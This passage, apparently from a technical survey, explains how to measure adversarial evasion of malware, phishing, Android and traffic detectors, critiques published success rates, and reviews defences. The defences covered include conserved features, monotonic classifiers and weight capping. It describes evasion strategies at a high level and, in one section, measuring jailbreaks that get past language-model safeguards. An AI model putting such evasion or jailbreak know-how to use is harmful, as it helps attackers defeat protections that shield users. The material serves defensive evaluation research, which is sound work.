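Fetterman (2026), in *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics*, narrowed the denominator further when testing language models that classify scripts written in PowerShell, a Windows command language. He rewrote only malicious scripts that the model had classified correctly, and kept only rewrites that passed checks for valid syntax and preserved behaviour. A model tuned for security work missed some rewrites that its general-purpose base model caught. The narrow denominator suits this comparison because any miss must come from the rewriting. But the miss rate among working rewrites excludes attempts that broke the script, so it is higher than the joint success rate whenever there are such attempts.

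### When two rates can be multiplied

For any set of attempts,

J = P(accepted) × P(works, given accepted) = P(works) × P(accepted, given works).

Each product is exact if the evaluator measures the conditional rate on the right group. Fetterman's miss rate fits the second form. *PhantomCall* fits the first, because it checks for preserved behaviour among the programs that evaded. The table gives the product of *PhantomCall*'s two rates for the most successful version of the attack in each setting. MalGraph and SAFE+GNN are neural networks that examine how a program's functions call one another.

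| Detector | False positive rate | Evaded | Kept their behaviour, among those that evaded | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 0.1% | 100% | 86.3% | 86.3% |
| MalConv | 1% | 99.5% | 87.0% | 86.5% |
| MalGraph | 0.1% | 96.8% | 90.0% | 87.1% |
| MalGraph | 1% | 96.9% | 93.0% | 90.2% |
| SAFE+GNN | 0.1% | 97.4% | 93.7% | 91.2% |
| SAFE+GNN | 1% | 85.0% | 97.0% | 82.4% |

MalConv is the easiest detector to evade, but attacks on SAFE+GNN at the 0.1% setting have a higher joint success rate because the altered programs more often kept working.

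The behaviour rates are estimates based on 211 to 300 programs per setting. They cover only malware whose original program made at least 20 calls to Windows functions in each of two test runs. The tested programs may not all have come from the most successful version of the attack.

The test is also lenient. A program passed if its sequence of calls differed from the original's by less than a threshold. The researchers compared two runs of each unmodified program and set the threshold above 99.5% of the differences. This allows for malware that behaves erratically, but they applied one threshold to every program in a setting, so a program that normally does the same thing every time could change a good deal and still pass.

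Scano and colleagues multiplied rates from different groups in their comparison of Android attacks. They multiplied each attack's raw success rates by its functional rate among the 50 apps they ran, which came from attacks on all the detectors. For the detector Drebin, this takes AdvDroidZero from 84% to 48% and their own attack, DroidBreaker, from 94% to 86%. (Multiplying 84% by AdvDroidZero's 56% actually gives 47%. The published figures mostly fit a factor nearer 57%.)

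The product equals the joint rate only if apps that evade Drebin are as likely to work as the sampled apps in general. That is doubtful for AdvDroidZero, which changed an average of 3,817 components per app in one collection and 9,317 in the other. More changes mean more chances to break the app, yet Scano and colleagues used the same 56% for both collections.

As with the fake IT notice, two separate rates a and b measured over all attempts give only a range:

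max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ J ≤ min(a, b).

If 84% of AdvDroidZero's apps evaded detection and 56% worked, between 40% and 56% did both. For DroidBreaker, 94% evaded detection and 92% worked, so between 86% and 92% did both. The two ranges don't overlap, so a larger share of DroidBreaker's apps did both, regardless of how evasion and breakage are related.

AdvDroidZero's true figure may be lower still. Of 100 of its apps, only 66 installed, yet 42 of the 50 that the researchers ran had no fatal errors. This suggests that they drew the 50 mainly from apps that had installed. In that case, only about 37% of all its apps worked (66% × 56%). If the raw 84% includes apps that did not install, multiplying it by 37% would give 31% instead of 48%.

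Chaudhary and Doppalpudi (2025), in *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction*, seem to have made the opposite mistake and counted invalid files twice. They tested their defence against attacks on Windows malware and checked the altered files in four ways:

| Check | Valid | Attack success | Success with function preserved | Overall success |
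|---|---|---|---|---|
| File structure | 94.2% | 28.7% | 27.0% | 25.5% |
| Sections | 91.8% | 29.3% | 26.9% | 24.7% |
| Import table | 96.1% | 27.2% | 26.1% | 25.1% |
| Entropy (randomness of the bytes) | 87.3% | 32.1% | 28.0% | 24.4% |
| Combined | 92.4% | 29.3% | 27.0% | 24.9% |

In the last row, 29.3% × 92.4% is 27.1%, close to the 27.0% in the fourth column. Multiplying by 92.4% again gives 25.0%, close to the 24.9% in the last column. Multiplying twice in this way matches the last column in every row to within about 0.1 percentage points. Unless the last column reflects a separate test, it applies the same discount twice, which makes the attack look weaker, and the defence stronger, than the data support.

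Another problem with the "combined" row is that each figure is the average of the four above it, even though a file has to pass all four checks at once. At most 87.3% of files can do that, because 12.7% fail the entropy check. If no file failed more than one check, the share would be only 69.4%. The checks also examine the file's form without running it, so even a corrected figure would not show that the malware still works.

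### How much a sample of 50 can tell

If researchers test 50 programs and 46 of them work, the rate in the sample is 92%, but another 50 would probably give a different number. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. It comes from a method that, over many repeated samples, captures the true rate about 95% of the time. For a rate p in a sample of n, one standard version, the Wilson interval, is

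[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For DroidBreaker's 46 out of 50, this gives about 81% to 97%, compared with the 42% to 69% given earlier for AdvDroidZero. If one treats the raw success rates against Drebin as exact, the corrected rates run from 76% to 91% for DroidBreaker and from 36% to 58% for AdvDroidZero. DroidBreaker still does better, but 50 apps are too few to support a figure as precise as 48% for AdvDroidZero.

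Even a perfect score should be reported with an interval. All 50 of the DroidBreaker apps ran without fatal errors, which is compatible with a true rate as low as 93%. The interval narrows only slowly as the sample grows. *PhantomCall*'s 86.3% for MalConv is based on 211 programs, and its interval still runs from 81% to 90%.

These intervals account only for random sampling error, not for a test that misses broken programs or a sample that leaves out the hardest cases.

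### Invalid inputs and the wrong kind of mistake

Some attacks produce invalid inputs, which could not exist or would not run. Suppose an attack makes 100 altered inputs, of which 40 are invalid. All 40 invalid inputs get past the detector, as do 30 of the 60 valid ones. An evaluator who counts every evasion reports a 70% success rate. One who discards the invalid inputs reports 50%, and one who counts them as failures reports 30%. Only the 30% figure can be the joint success rate, because the attacker made 100 attempts and can use only 30 of the results.

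In *NETGUISE*, Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy (2026) count invalid inputs as failures unless they state otherwise. They studied how someone evading censorship could disguise blocked traffic as traffic from an allowed application. The censor's classifier judges a connection by its first 30 packets. The attack may only enlarge or delay packets, within set limits on added data and delay, and must keep their number, order and direction.

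Under this rule, an attack's success rate cannot exceed its share of valid inputs, so readers can check the figures. For Amoeba, an earlier attack that Wu and colleagues tested for comparison, the success rate and the share of valid inputs both average 78.5% over three collections of traffic. If the rule applied throughout, every valid connection that Amoeba produced must have been misclassified. That is possible, but surprising enough that readers would want to see the separate counts.

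Evaluators also have to decide which wrong labels count. An untargeted success rate counts any label other than the true one, while a targeted rate counts only the label the attacker chose. The attack by Wu and colleagues averaged a 56.3% untargeted success rate and a 33.2% targeted rate on a collection of encrypted traffic when it had to handle each packet before seeing the next.

If the attacker always aims for an application that the censor allows, the share of connections that get through lies between 33.2% and 56.3%. The untargeted figure, 56.3%, may include connections that the censor would block. The collection includes voice calls and command-and-control traffic, which an operator uses to direct other machines. A censor might block both, so, as in Sheatsley and colleagues' network data, mistaking one for the other counts as a success without getting the connection through. The targeted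 figure, 33.2%, leaves out connections that pass as a different allowed application from the one the attacker chose, such as a chat service when he aimed for streaming.

For the import attack, the untargeted rate is the right one because any wrong label lets malware pass as harmless. Dautartas and colleagues used one class for malware and five for harmless software, such as office tools and media players. They also measured how often the detector assigned the class the attacker intended. With 20 added imports, it did so for 99% of the programs that evaded, or about 69% of all malware. The 99% would mean little without the evasion rate, since an attack that got only two programs out of 100 past the detector could score 100% on this measure. Dautartas and colleagues suggest that malware labelled as a trusted kind of software might face fewer restrictions, but acknowledge that this is untested.

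### A rate belongs to a threshold and a budget

An attack's success rate means little without the detector's false positive rate, because a detector can stop every attack by rejecting every input. Against SAFE+GNN, one version of the attack in *PhantomCall* succeeded 88.7% of the time when the detector rejected 0.1% of harmless programs, and 64.5% when it rejected 1%. Someone comparing two attacks at different thresholds could mistake the effect of the threshold for a difference between the attacks.

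Chaudhary and Doppalpudi report that their defence cut average attack success from 72.3% to 34.4%. They also report a "clean accuracy" of 91.0%, which they define as the share of benign samples classified correctly, so the defended detector rejects 9% of harmless programs. The undefended one rejects almost as many, 8.6%, so the defence didn't lower attack success by rejecting more harmless programs. But a company that scans a million harmless files a day would get 90,000 false alarms, and these figures don't show how well the defence would work at a threshold that kept false alarms to a number the company could tolerate.

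Success rates depend just as much on what the attacker knows while making the changes. Wu and colleagues' attack reached 82.0% targeted success on the encrypted traffic when it could examine all 30 packets before altering the first, but only 33.2% when it had to finalize each packet before seeing the next. On mobile traffic, success fell from 81.8% to 5.6%. The researchers present the higher figures as an upper bound, because an attacker on a live connection can't see later packets in advance.

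The gap between two attacks' success rates can depend on how many queries they are allowed. Against Drebin, before any correction for broken apps, DroidBreaker succeeded with 94% of apps within ten queries and AdvDroidZero with 65%. At 40 queries, DroidBreaker was still at 94% and AdvDroidZero had reached 84%, so the gap had narrowed from 29 percentage points to 10. The gap at ten queries is the relevant one for a defender who blocks an account after ten suspicious files.

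Apart from the queries they need, attacks also differ in how much data and delay they add, and an attack that adds less of one can add more of the other. On the encrypted traffic, the packet-by-packet attack added 3.0% to the data sent, compared with 19.8% for an earlier attack called BAP. But it added 49.9% to the connection's duration, nearly all of the 50% it was allowed, while BAP added 26.7%. Which attack burdens the user less depends on whether they mind delay or data charges more.

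Reported attack speeds should also account for the time spent on failed attempts. *PhantomCall* reports successful variants per hour, but counts only the time spent on attempts that succeeded. Against SAFE+GNN at the 0.1% setting, the full attack scores 42 per hour. A version without its main component scores 55 per hour, although it succeeded with only 0.9% of programs. If its failures took as long as its successes, it would produce one successful variant about every two hours. Another attack in the comparison scores 1,352 per hour against MalGraph, but it alters only feature lists and produces no runnable programs.

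### How repeated tries change the rate

If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A phishing email with a joint success rate of only 2% can still be a serious threat, because an attacker may need just one password. If he sends it to 50 employees and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one falls for it is 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%.

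The formula doesn't hold when attempts keep failing on the same inputs or people. Suppose one person in 50 believes every such email and the other 49 believe none. The average success rate per email is still 2%, but sending 50 emails to one randomly chosen person also succeeds only 2% of the time.

AdvDroidZero's results against Drebin show a similar pattern. If four rounds of ten queries had been independent, each with a 65% chance of success, 98.5% of the apps would have evaded detection within 40 queries, but only 84% did. DroidBreaker gained nothing from its last 30 queries, which suggests that the remaining six apps were much harder for it. Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker, who can learn from a rejected version what to change in the next. And p can fall during the attack if the provider starts blocking similar messages.

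A report should say whether its success rate is per attempt or per original input. Suppose an attacker makes 20 variants of each of 100 programs. Of the 2,000 variants, 100 both reach the goal and pass as harmless, and these come from 60 of the programs. The success rate is then 5% per variant and 60% per program.

### Warning signs in published results

Some studies report how far an attack lowers the detector's accuracy. The size of that drop depends mostly on the mix of malicious and harmless inputs. The high-threshold email filter from the opening example caught 80 of the 100 phishing emails among 10,000. It made 30 mistakes, so its accuracy was 99.7%. If an attack gets all 100 phishing emails through, accuracy falls only to 98.9%. In a test set with 100 phishing and 100 harmless emails, and no false positives, the same attack would lower accuracy from 90% to 50%. Accuracy also falls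 when the filter rejects more harmless mail, as it did in Ahmed and Pourmoafi's experiment, but this doesn't help a phisher.

Counts of the antivirus products that flag an app need similar care. Scano and colleagues submitted their apps to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about 70 products. On average, 27% of the products flagged the original apps and 13% flagged the modified ones. An app that nine products still flag will get past the others, so whether the attack succeeds depends on which product protects the phone. The lower average therefore doesn't mean that the attack worked half the time. As a control, the researchers signed the apps with a new certificate without changing their code. This lowered the figure to 22%, so more than a third of the fall needed no attack on a learned model.

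If a stronger attacker appears to do worse, Gilmer and colleagues treat that as a sign of a faulty evaluation. This happened with Lapid and colleagues' retrained detector, against which larger changes succeeded less often. Extra knowledge should not lower success either, because an attacker who knows about the defence can still use an attack that ignores it. In Chaudhary and Doppalpudi's tests, an adaptive attack designed around the defence succeeded 31.5% of the time, while a standard attack that ignored it succeeded 37.2% of the time. They take the similar rates across attacks as evidence of genuine robustness. More likely, the adaptive attack was weaker than it could have been, although different limits on the size of the changes might explain some of the gap.

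The same reasoning applies to averages over several attacks. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi's average of 34.4% is lower than the 37.2% an attacker would get by choosing the best attack in their comparison. If different attacks succeed on different programs, an attacker who tried them all would succeed on more programs than with the best attack alone.

### When an answer passes the filter but is useless

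When a language model has a filter, the attacker likewise needs an answer that passes the filter and helps him do what he intended. An answer that passes but is wrong, or too vague to act on, fails the goal condition. If 60 of 100 requests produce an answer that passes, and a quarter of those answers are useful, the joint success rate is 15%. Nikolić and colleagues (2025) found in *The Jailbreak Tax* that getting around a model's safeguards can make its answers less accurate, so an evaluator who counts every answer that isn't a refusal as a success will overstate the danger.

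### What a report should state

- How many malicious inputs the researchers started with, and how many the detector caught before the attack.
- How many attempts produced a usable input, how many evaded, and how many did both, with the test used for the attacker's goal.
- Which wrong labels count as acceptance.
- How the researchers chose any smaller sample, with an interval for each rate based on it.
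- The detector's false positive rate at the threshold used.
- What the attacker knew, when he knew it, and whether he adapted the attack to the defence.
- The number of tries allowed per input, and the queries, time and other costs, including those of failed attempts.

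## How can a defender make the two requirements conflict?

Whether evading a detector also spoils the attack depends largely on what the detector relies on. If the filter relied only on the link to the watch seller's shop, he could evade it only by removing the link, and then nobody could order a watch. If office words lower the filter's score, he can easily evade it by adding them and keeping the link.

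A detector is hard to evade when it relies on properties that the attack cannot give up. Relying on properties that merely accompany attacks, a flaw that Panum and colleagues call over-attribution, makes evasion easy. But the properties an attack needs are often poor at separating it from harmless material. A phishing email may need a link, for example, but genuine emails contain links too. A defender who relies on such properties may therefore have to accept more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

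### The cheapest way past a phishing detector

*Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (March 2026) measures the minimal evasion cost, which it defines as the lowest total cost of changes that gets a rejected phishing site past the detector. The cost is infinite if the detector rejects every version of the site that the attacker can reach.

*Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* describes each site by 30 features, each with the value −1 (typical of phishing), 0 (neutral) or 1 (typical of a legitimate site). The attacker may only raise these values. The researchers score each change by how long it takes, since half of all phishing campaigns last less than about a day. A change that a phisher can make within a day scores 1, and one that takes weeks scores 4.

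| Kind of feature | Examples | Cost of one step | Cost from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | Security certificate, where the page's links lead | 1 | 2 |
| Intermediate | Length of the domain's registration, listing by Google | 3 | 6 |
| Infrastructure | Age of the domain, amount of traffic | 4 | 8 |

In a stricter version of this price list, no phisher can raise an infrastructure feature to 1 at any cost.

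An invented detector with three features shows how the measure works. Let c be the certificate, l the links and a the age of the domain. The detector computes

score = −1 − 2c − 0.5l − 1.5a

and rejects the site if the score is 0 or higher. A phishing site with −1 for all three scores 3. If the phisher raises the certificate to 1, the score falls to −1 and the detector accepts the site, at a cost of 2. No change that costs 1 is enough, so the minimal evasion cost is 2.

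Now suppose the defender drops the certificate and uses

score = 1 − 0.5l − 1.5a.

The phishing site still scores 3, but the cheapest evasion now raises the domain's age to 1 and the links to 0, which costs 9. Under the strict price list, the lowest score the phisher can reach is 0.5, so he cannot evade the detector. The detector also now blocks some genuine businesses. A new online shop with a good certificate and good links but a new domain scored −2 before and scores 2 now.

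The researchers trained four models: logistic regression, a random forest and two versions of gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees. They then computed the exact minimal evasion cost for 300 phishing sites that all four models had caught, searching up to a total cost of 18.

| Features used | Accuracy without an attack | Median evasion cost | Sites with no evasion under strict costs |
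|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 92.7–96.5% | 2 | 0% |
| Eight, mostly infrastructure, plus the certificate | 86.9–90.4% | 2 | 0% for logistic regression, 17–19% for the others |
| Seven surface features | 86.2–87.1% | 1 | Not reported |

With all 30 features and the ordinary price list, each model's three most frequently changed features accounted for more than 80% of the changes in its cheapest evasions. For one boosted-tree model, these were the certificate, where the page's links lead, and where its forms send data.

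The second row shows how one cheap feature can undo the benefit of expensive ones. Nearly all the cheapest evasions began by improving the site's certificate. The 17–19% of sites that could not evade the detector already had a good certificate, so the phisher had nothing cheap left to improve. For sites that could still evade it, the median cost of evasion was the same as before.

These results depend on the weight assigned to each kind of change. When the researchers doubled the weights for surface changes, the median total for evading one model doubled to 4, so the figure of 2 has little meaning by itself. Halving or doubling the weights for infrastructure changes left the median at 2, because the evasions with the lowest totals rarely used those features. The finding that surface changes are usually enough therefore depends less on the weights than any particular total does. It still comes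 from an old collection of websites, and the researchers changed feature lists without building pages or showing them to anyone.

### What the theorem on cheap changes proves

The researchers also prove a limit on robustness. Let c_min be the lowest cost of any single change, and suppose that a share α of the phishing sites a detector catches could each get past it with one change at that cost. Then at least a share α of the caught sites have a minimal evasion cost of c_min or less, because a site's minimal cost cannot exceed the cost of any evasion that works. If α is at least one half, the median minimal evasion cost is also at most c_min.

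The researchers conclude from this that no type of model can do better unless the defender changes the features or their costs. The proof doesn't support so broad a claim, because α depends on the model. A model given all 30 features could put no weight on the low-cost ones, and then no low-cost change would affect its classification. The theorem doesn't explain the median of 2 either, since only 31% of sites could evade detection at a cost of 1 when the models used all the features. The better evidence is that four different models had the same median, but all four were standard models that the researchers had not trained to resist evasion.

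The theorem also assumes that the costs are known and the same for every attacker. A phisher who registered a domain months ago or broke into an old website already has an old domain and pays nothing extra for its age. The strict price list rules him out, so the 17–19% may overstate how many sites could not get past the detector. A high evasion cost protects people only if the phisher has no cheaper way to reach them, such as text messages.

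### Features that malicious code needs

Tong and colleagues looked for "conserved features" of malicious PDF files, which an attacker cannot change individually without breaking the attack. If a file attacks the reader's computer through a script, for example, the entry that launches the script is likely to be conserved. A missing author name may also help to separate malicious files from harmless ones, but only because attackers haven't bothered to add one, so that feature is not conserved.

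The researchers found eight conserved features among the 6,087 used by SL2013, an earlier version of Hidost, and seven among Hidost's 961. When they used a standard statistical method to pick eight useful features for SL2013, only three were conserved. Nothing in ordinary training makes a detector favor the features that attackers have to keep.

A version of SL2013 that used only the conserved features stopped every attack by EvadeML, the method by Xu and colleagues that Dang and colleagues later outperformed. But harmless PDF files contain scripts too. When the threshold was set to reject 4% of harmless files, it missed 11% of malicious ones even when nobody was trying to evade it, which makes it impractical.

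Tong and colleagues therefore kept all the features and retrained the detectors on simulated attacks. In each round, they searched for changes to the feature lists that would evade the current detector, labeled the results malicious, added them to the training data, and trained again. The simulated attacker could change any feature in one version, and any except the conserved ones in another. The table shows EvadeML's success rates on 100 test files. An EvadeML attack succeeds only if the file evades the detector and behaves maliciously in a sandbox, so these are joint success rates.

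| Detector | Original | Retrained, any feature can change | Retrained, conserved features fixed | Retrained on EvadeML's own files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 84% | 38% | 13% | 4% |
| Hidost | 98% | 30% | 0% | 2% |

Holding a handful of conserved features fixed in the simulated attacks made them much better preparation for real ones. Detectors retrained this way stopped every attack by MalGAN, which only adds features. Retraining on EvadeML worked about as well against EvadeML itself, but in most cases it gave no protection against MalGAN.

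The loss in performance was small overall, but the retrained Hidost and SL2013 caught somewhat fewer malicious files at the very low false positive rates a real service would need.

Conserved features help only if the detector can read them, so an attacker can keep what the attack needs but hide it from the software that extracts the features. In one test, Tong and colleagues put scripts in parts of the file that SL2013 and Hidost do not record. In another, they wrote the names of important items in an encoding that a third detector's software failed to recognise. The second attack got every file past the version of that detector that used only conserved features, but only 2% past the version retrained on all its features with the conserved ones fixed.

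### Scores that cannot fall when something is added

Padding an email with harmless words works only if some words lower the score. Incer and colleagues took this option away from malware authors with a *monotonic* classifier. As *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) explains, such a classifier guarantees that

f(x) ≤ f(x′) whenever x ≤ x′,

where f is the score and x ≤ x′ means that no feature is lower in x′ than in x. Adding content that only raises features can therefore never make a program look less malicious. With a filter of this kind that counts words, the watch seller could add "agenda" and "minutes" all day without lowering his score.

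The classifier also can no longer count anything in an input's favour. In a genuine invoice, for example, ordinary business words can't make up for a suspicious link. This restriction lowered the detection rate of Incer and colleagues' detector by 13% in a test that took account of when programs appeared. They regarded the drop as a trade-off for security, according to *More Is Never Less* (2026).

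*Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (Chistyakov, Lobacheva and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to logs of what a program does while it runs. Each new line in the log can raise the program's score but never lower it, so malware gains nothing by adding normal-looking activity. For the same reason, later normal activity cannot clear a false alarm on a harmless program.

The loss in detection may depend on the choice of features. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) proves that, with suitable processing of the features, any robust classifier can be rewritten as a monotonic one that performs equally well. Monotonicity therefore need not reduce detection any more than robustness already does, but the defender still has to find the right processing. *More Is Never Less* examines the text strings in a program one at a time and keeps only the strongest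 evidence of each kind, so added strings cannot dilute that evidence as they could an average.

The guarantee covers only added content. An attacker who can remove or disguise suspicious content can still lower his score, as the watch seller would by replacing "cheap" with "inexpensive". Monotonic classifiers therefore suit cases where attackers can easily add content but removing it tends to break the attack.

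### Making the attacker change more

A third method works even if the defender doesn't know which features the attack needs. Demontis, Melis and colleagues limited how much any one feature could contribute to the score of the Android detector Drebin in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017). Drebin adds up the weights of the features it finds in an app, so an attacker who changes K features can lower the score by at most the sum of the K largest weights, ignoring their signs. If the defender caps the weights, the attacker has to change more features to lower the score by the same amount.

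In the experiments, the largest weight averaged about 2.5 in the ordinary detector and 0.5 in the capped one. A hypothetical app with a score of 4 would need at least two changes to evade the ordinary detector and at least nine to evade the capped one. Capping the weights makes the two requirements conflict because each additional change may break the app.

The threshold was set to reject 1% of harmless apps, and the attacker knew everything about the detector. Changing two features cut the ordinary detector's detection rate to 60%, and the attacker had to change fifteen to cut the capped detector's rate as far. Demontis and colleagues describe the improvement as about tenfold, though these counts give a factor of 7.5. Without an attack, the capped detector caught only slightly less malware than the ordinary one.

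Another version of the detector used only features from the app's manifest, the file that declares its components and permissions. An attacker cannot easily remove these features, but when there was no attack, this version detected considerably less malware than the one that used all the features. As with conserved features, features that were hard to remove were not necessarily good at distinguishing malware from harmless apps.

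Capping the weights doesn't help against an attacker who can make very many changes. After enough additions, the malware's feature list became almost the same as a harmless app's, and no learning method could separate the two. Demontis and colleagues expect that so many changes would be hard to make without breaking the app or leaving traces. They did not test this, because they changed feature lists and assumed the apps would keep working.

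### Does training on unrealistic attacks help?

Defenders often train detectors on simulated attacks that no real object could match, because these are quick to produce. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022), Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues needed 0.002 seconds to make an unrealistic example of Windows malware and 45 seconds to make a realistic one. In three fields, they trained models on each kind of example and then attacked them with realistic ones. The table gives the share of attack examples that the models still classified correctly.

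| Task | No training on attacks | Trained on unrealistic attacks | Trained on realistic attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text: film reviews | 5% | 9% | 18% |
| Text: offensive tweets | 12% | 19% | 43% |
| Text: news topics | 16% | 17% | 26% |
| Botnet traffic: Neris | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic: Rbot | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic: Virut | 71% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | 76.25% | 76.83% | 95.24% |

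For text, the unrealistic attack altered single characters and the realistic one replaced words with synonyms. Training on text with altered characters gave some protection against the synonym attack. Training on text with synonym replacements gave more, but the attack still usually succeeded.

For botnet traffic, training on ordinary PGD worked as well as training on an attack that obeyed the rules of network traffic. Both attacks mainly exploited the same feature, the number of bytes sent through a certain port, so a model trained to withstand one could withstand the other. The attack that obeyed the rules still changed lists of features, not the traffic itself. The researchers say these lists could be turned back into traffic, but they did not do so in the experiment.

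PGD training barely helped the malware detector. Dyrmishi and colleagues also trained it on examples from an attack that obeyed some of the rules for Windows programs, but this did not improve it. Using 6,000 unrealistic examples instead of 1,500 didn't help either.

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain these differences by comparing how the attacks changed the inputs. They measured the cosine of the angle between the realistic and unrealistic changes, which is 1 when both point in the same direction. It averaged about 0.9 for text, 0.88 to 0.97 for botnet traffic and 0.39 for malware, where the realistic changes were also far larger. Training on unrealistic attacks seems to help when they cover the changes that real attackers make. This pattern is plausible, but three fields are too few to predict the result in a fourth.

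Tong and colleagues' PDF experiments are consistent with this. Training on unrestricted changes to feature lists partly protected the detectors SL2013 and Hidost, but another detector, which examined the files' content, went from stopping 2% of EvadeML's attacks to stopping all of them. Their MalGAN results also show that a detector trained on one realistic attack can fail against another.

Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train your Antivirus*, tried to cover everything an attacker could do instead of copying one attack. Their detector was a component of a commercial antivirus product that reads reports of what a program did in a sandbox, such as which files it opened. They first listed the changes an attacker could make to a real program without breaking it. The attacker could add actions or rename a file, for instance, but not remove an action. A separate program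 then learned by trial and error which of these changes evaded the detector. The researchers retrained the detector on the results and repeated the process 15 times.

| Training of the detector | Attack success, up to 1,000 changes | Attack success, up to 2,000 changes |
|---|---|---|
| None against attacks | 73.8% | 80.2% |
| On gradient-based attacks | 72.2% | 71.8% |
| On permitted changes | 0.0% | 1.6% |

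Accuracy on unaltered programs stayed at about 99%. For the final test, the researchers trained a new attacker from scratch against the finished detector, which is a better check than reusing the old attacker. But this attacker could make only the changes on their list, so the test doesn't show how well the detector works against an attacker who finds another kind of change.

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also prove that a detector's robustness equals one minus the success rate of the best possible attacker. Testing a detector against a trained attacker doesn't guarantee its robustness, because they don't know whether that attacker is the best possible one. If it fails, it may just have searched badly.

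The training data also only approximated real modified programs. The researchers ran 26,200 real programs and altered the reports rather than the programs, because running every modified version would have taken about seven years instead of 45 hours. They confirmed on a handful of programs that such changes were possible. The malware came from only three families and ran without a network connection, so the near-zero success rates may not hold for more varied malware.

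### Limiting what the attacker can learn

A defender can also make evasions harder to find without changing the detector's features, for example by limiting how many inputs each account can submit. In the phishing study, the researchers replaced their exact search with a simple one restricted to 50 queries per site. When all 30 features were in use and the attacker could spend 2 units, this raised the share of sites that failed to evade the detector by at most eight percentage points. With 500 queries, the difference nearly disappeared. A limit well below 50 might achieve more, but it could also block a company that sends many similar invoices or a developer who scans many versions of a program.

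Hiding the score gives the attacker less information, but Dang and colleagues' attack needed only the verdict. Honest senders also lose information, since a business whose invoice the filter rejects cannot tell whether it narrowly missed the threshold or needs to rewrite the whole message.

A stricter threshold raises the evasion cost. Suppose the three-feature detector rejects any site that scores −1 or more, instead of 0 or more. The phishing site with the improved certificate scores −1, so the phisher must also improve the links by one step, and his cost rises from 2 to 3. But the detector now also blocks a genuine shop with a good certificate, poor links and a new domain, because it scores −1 too.
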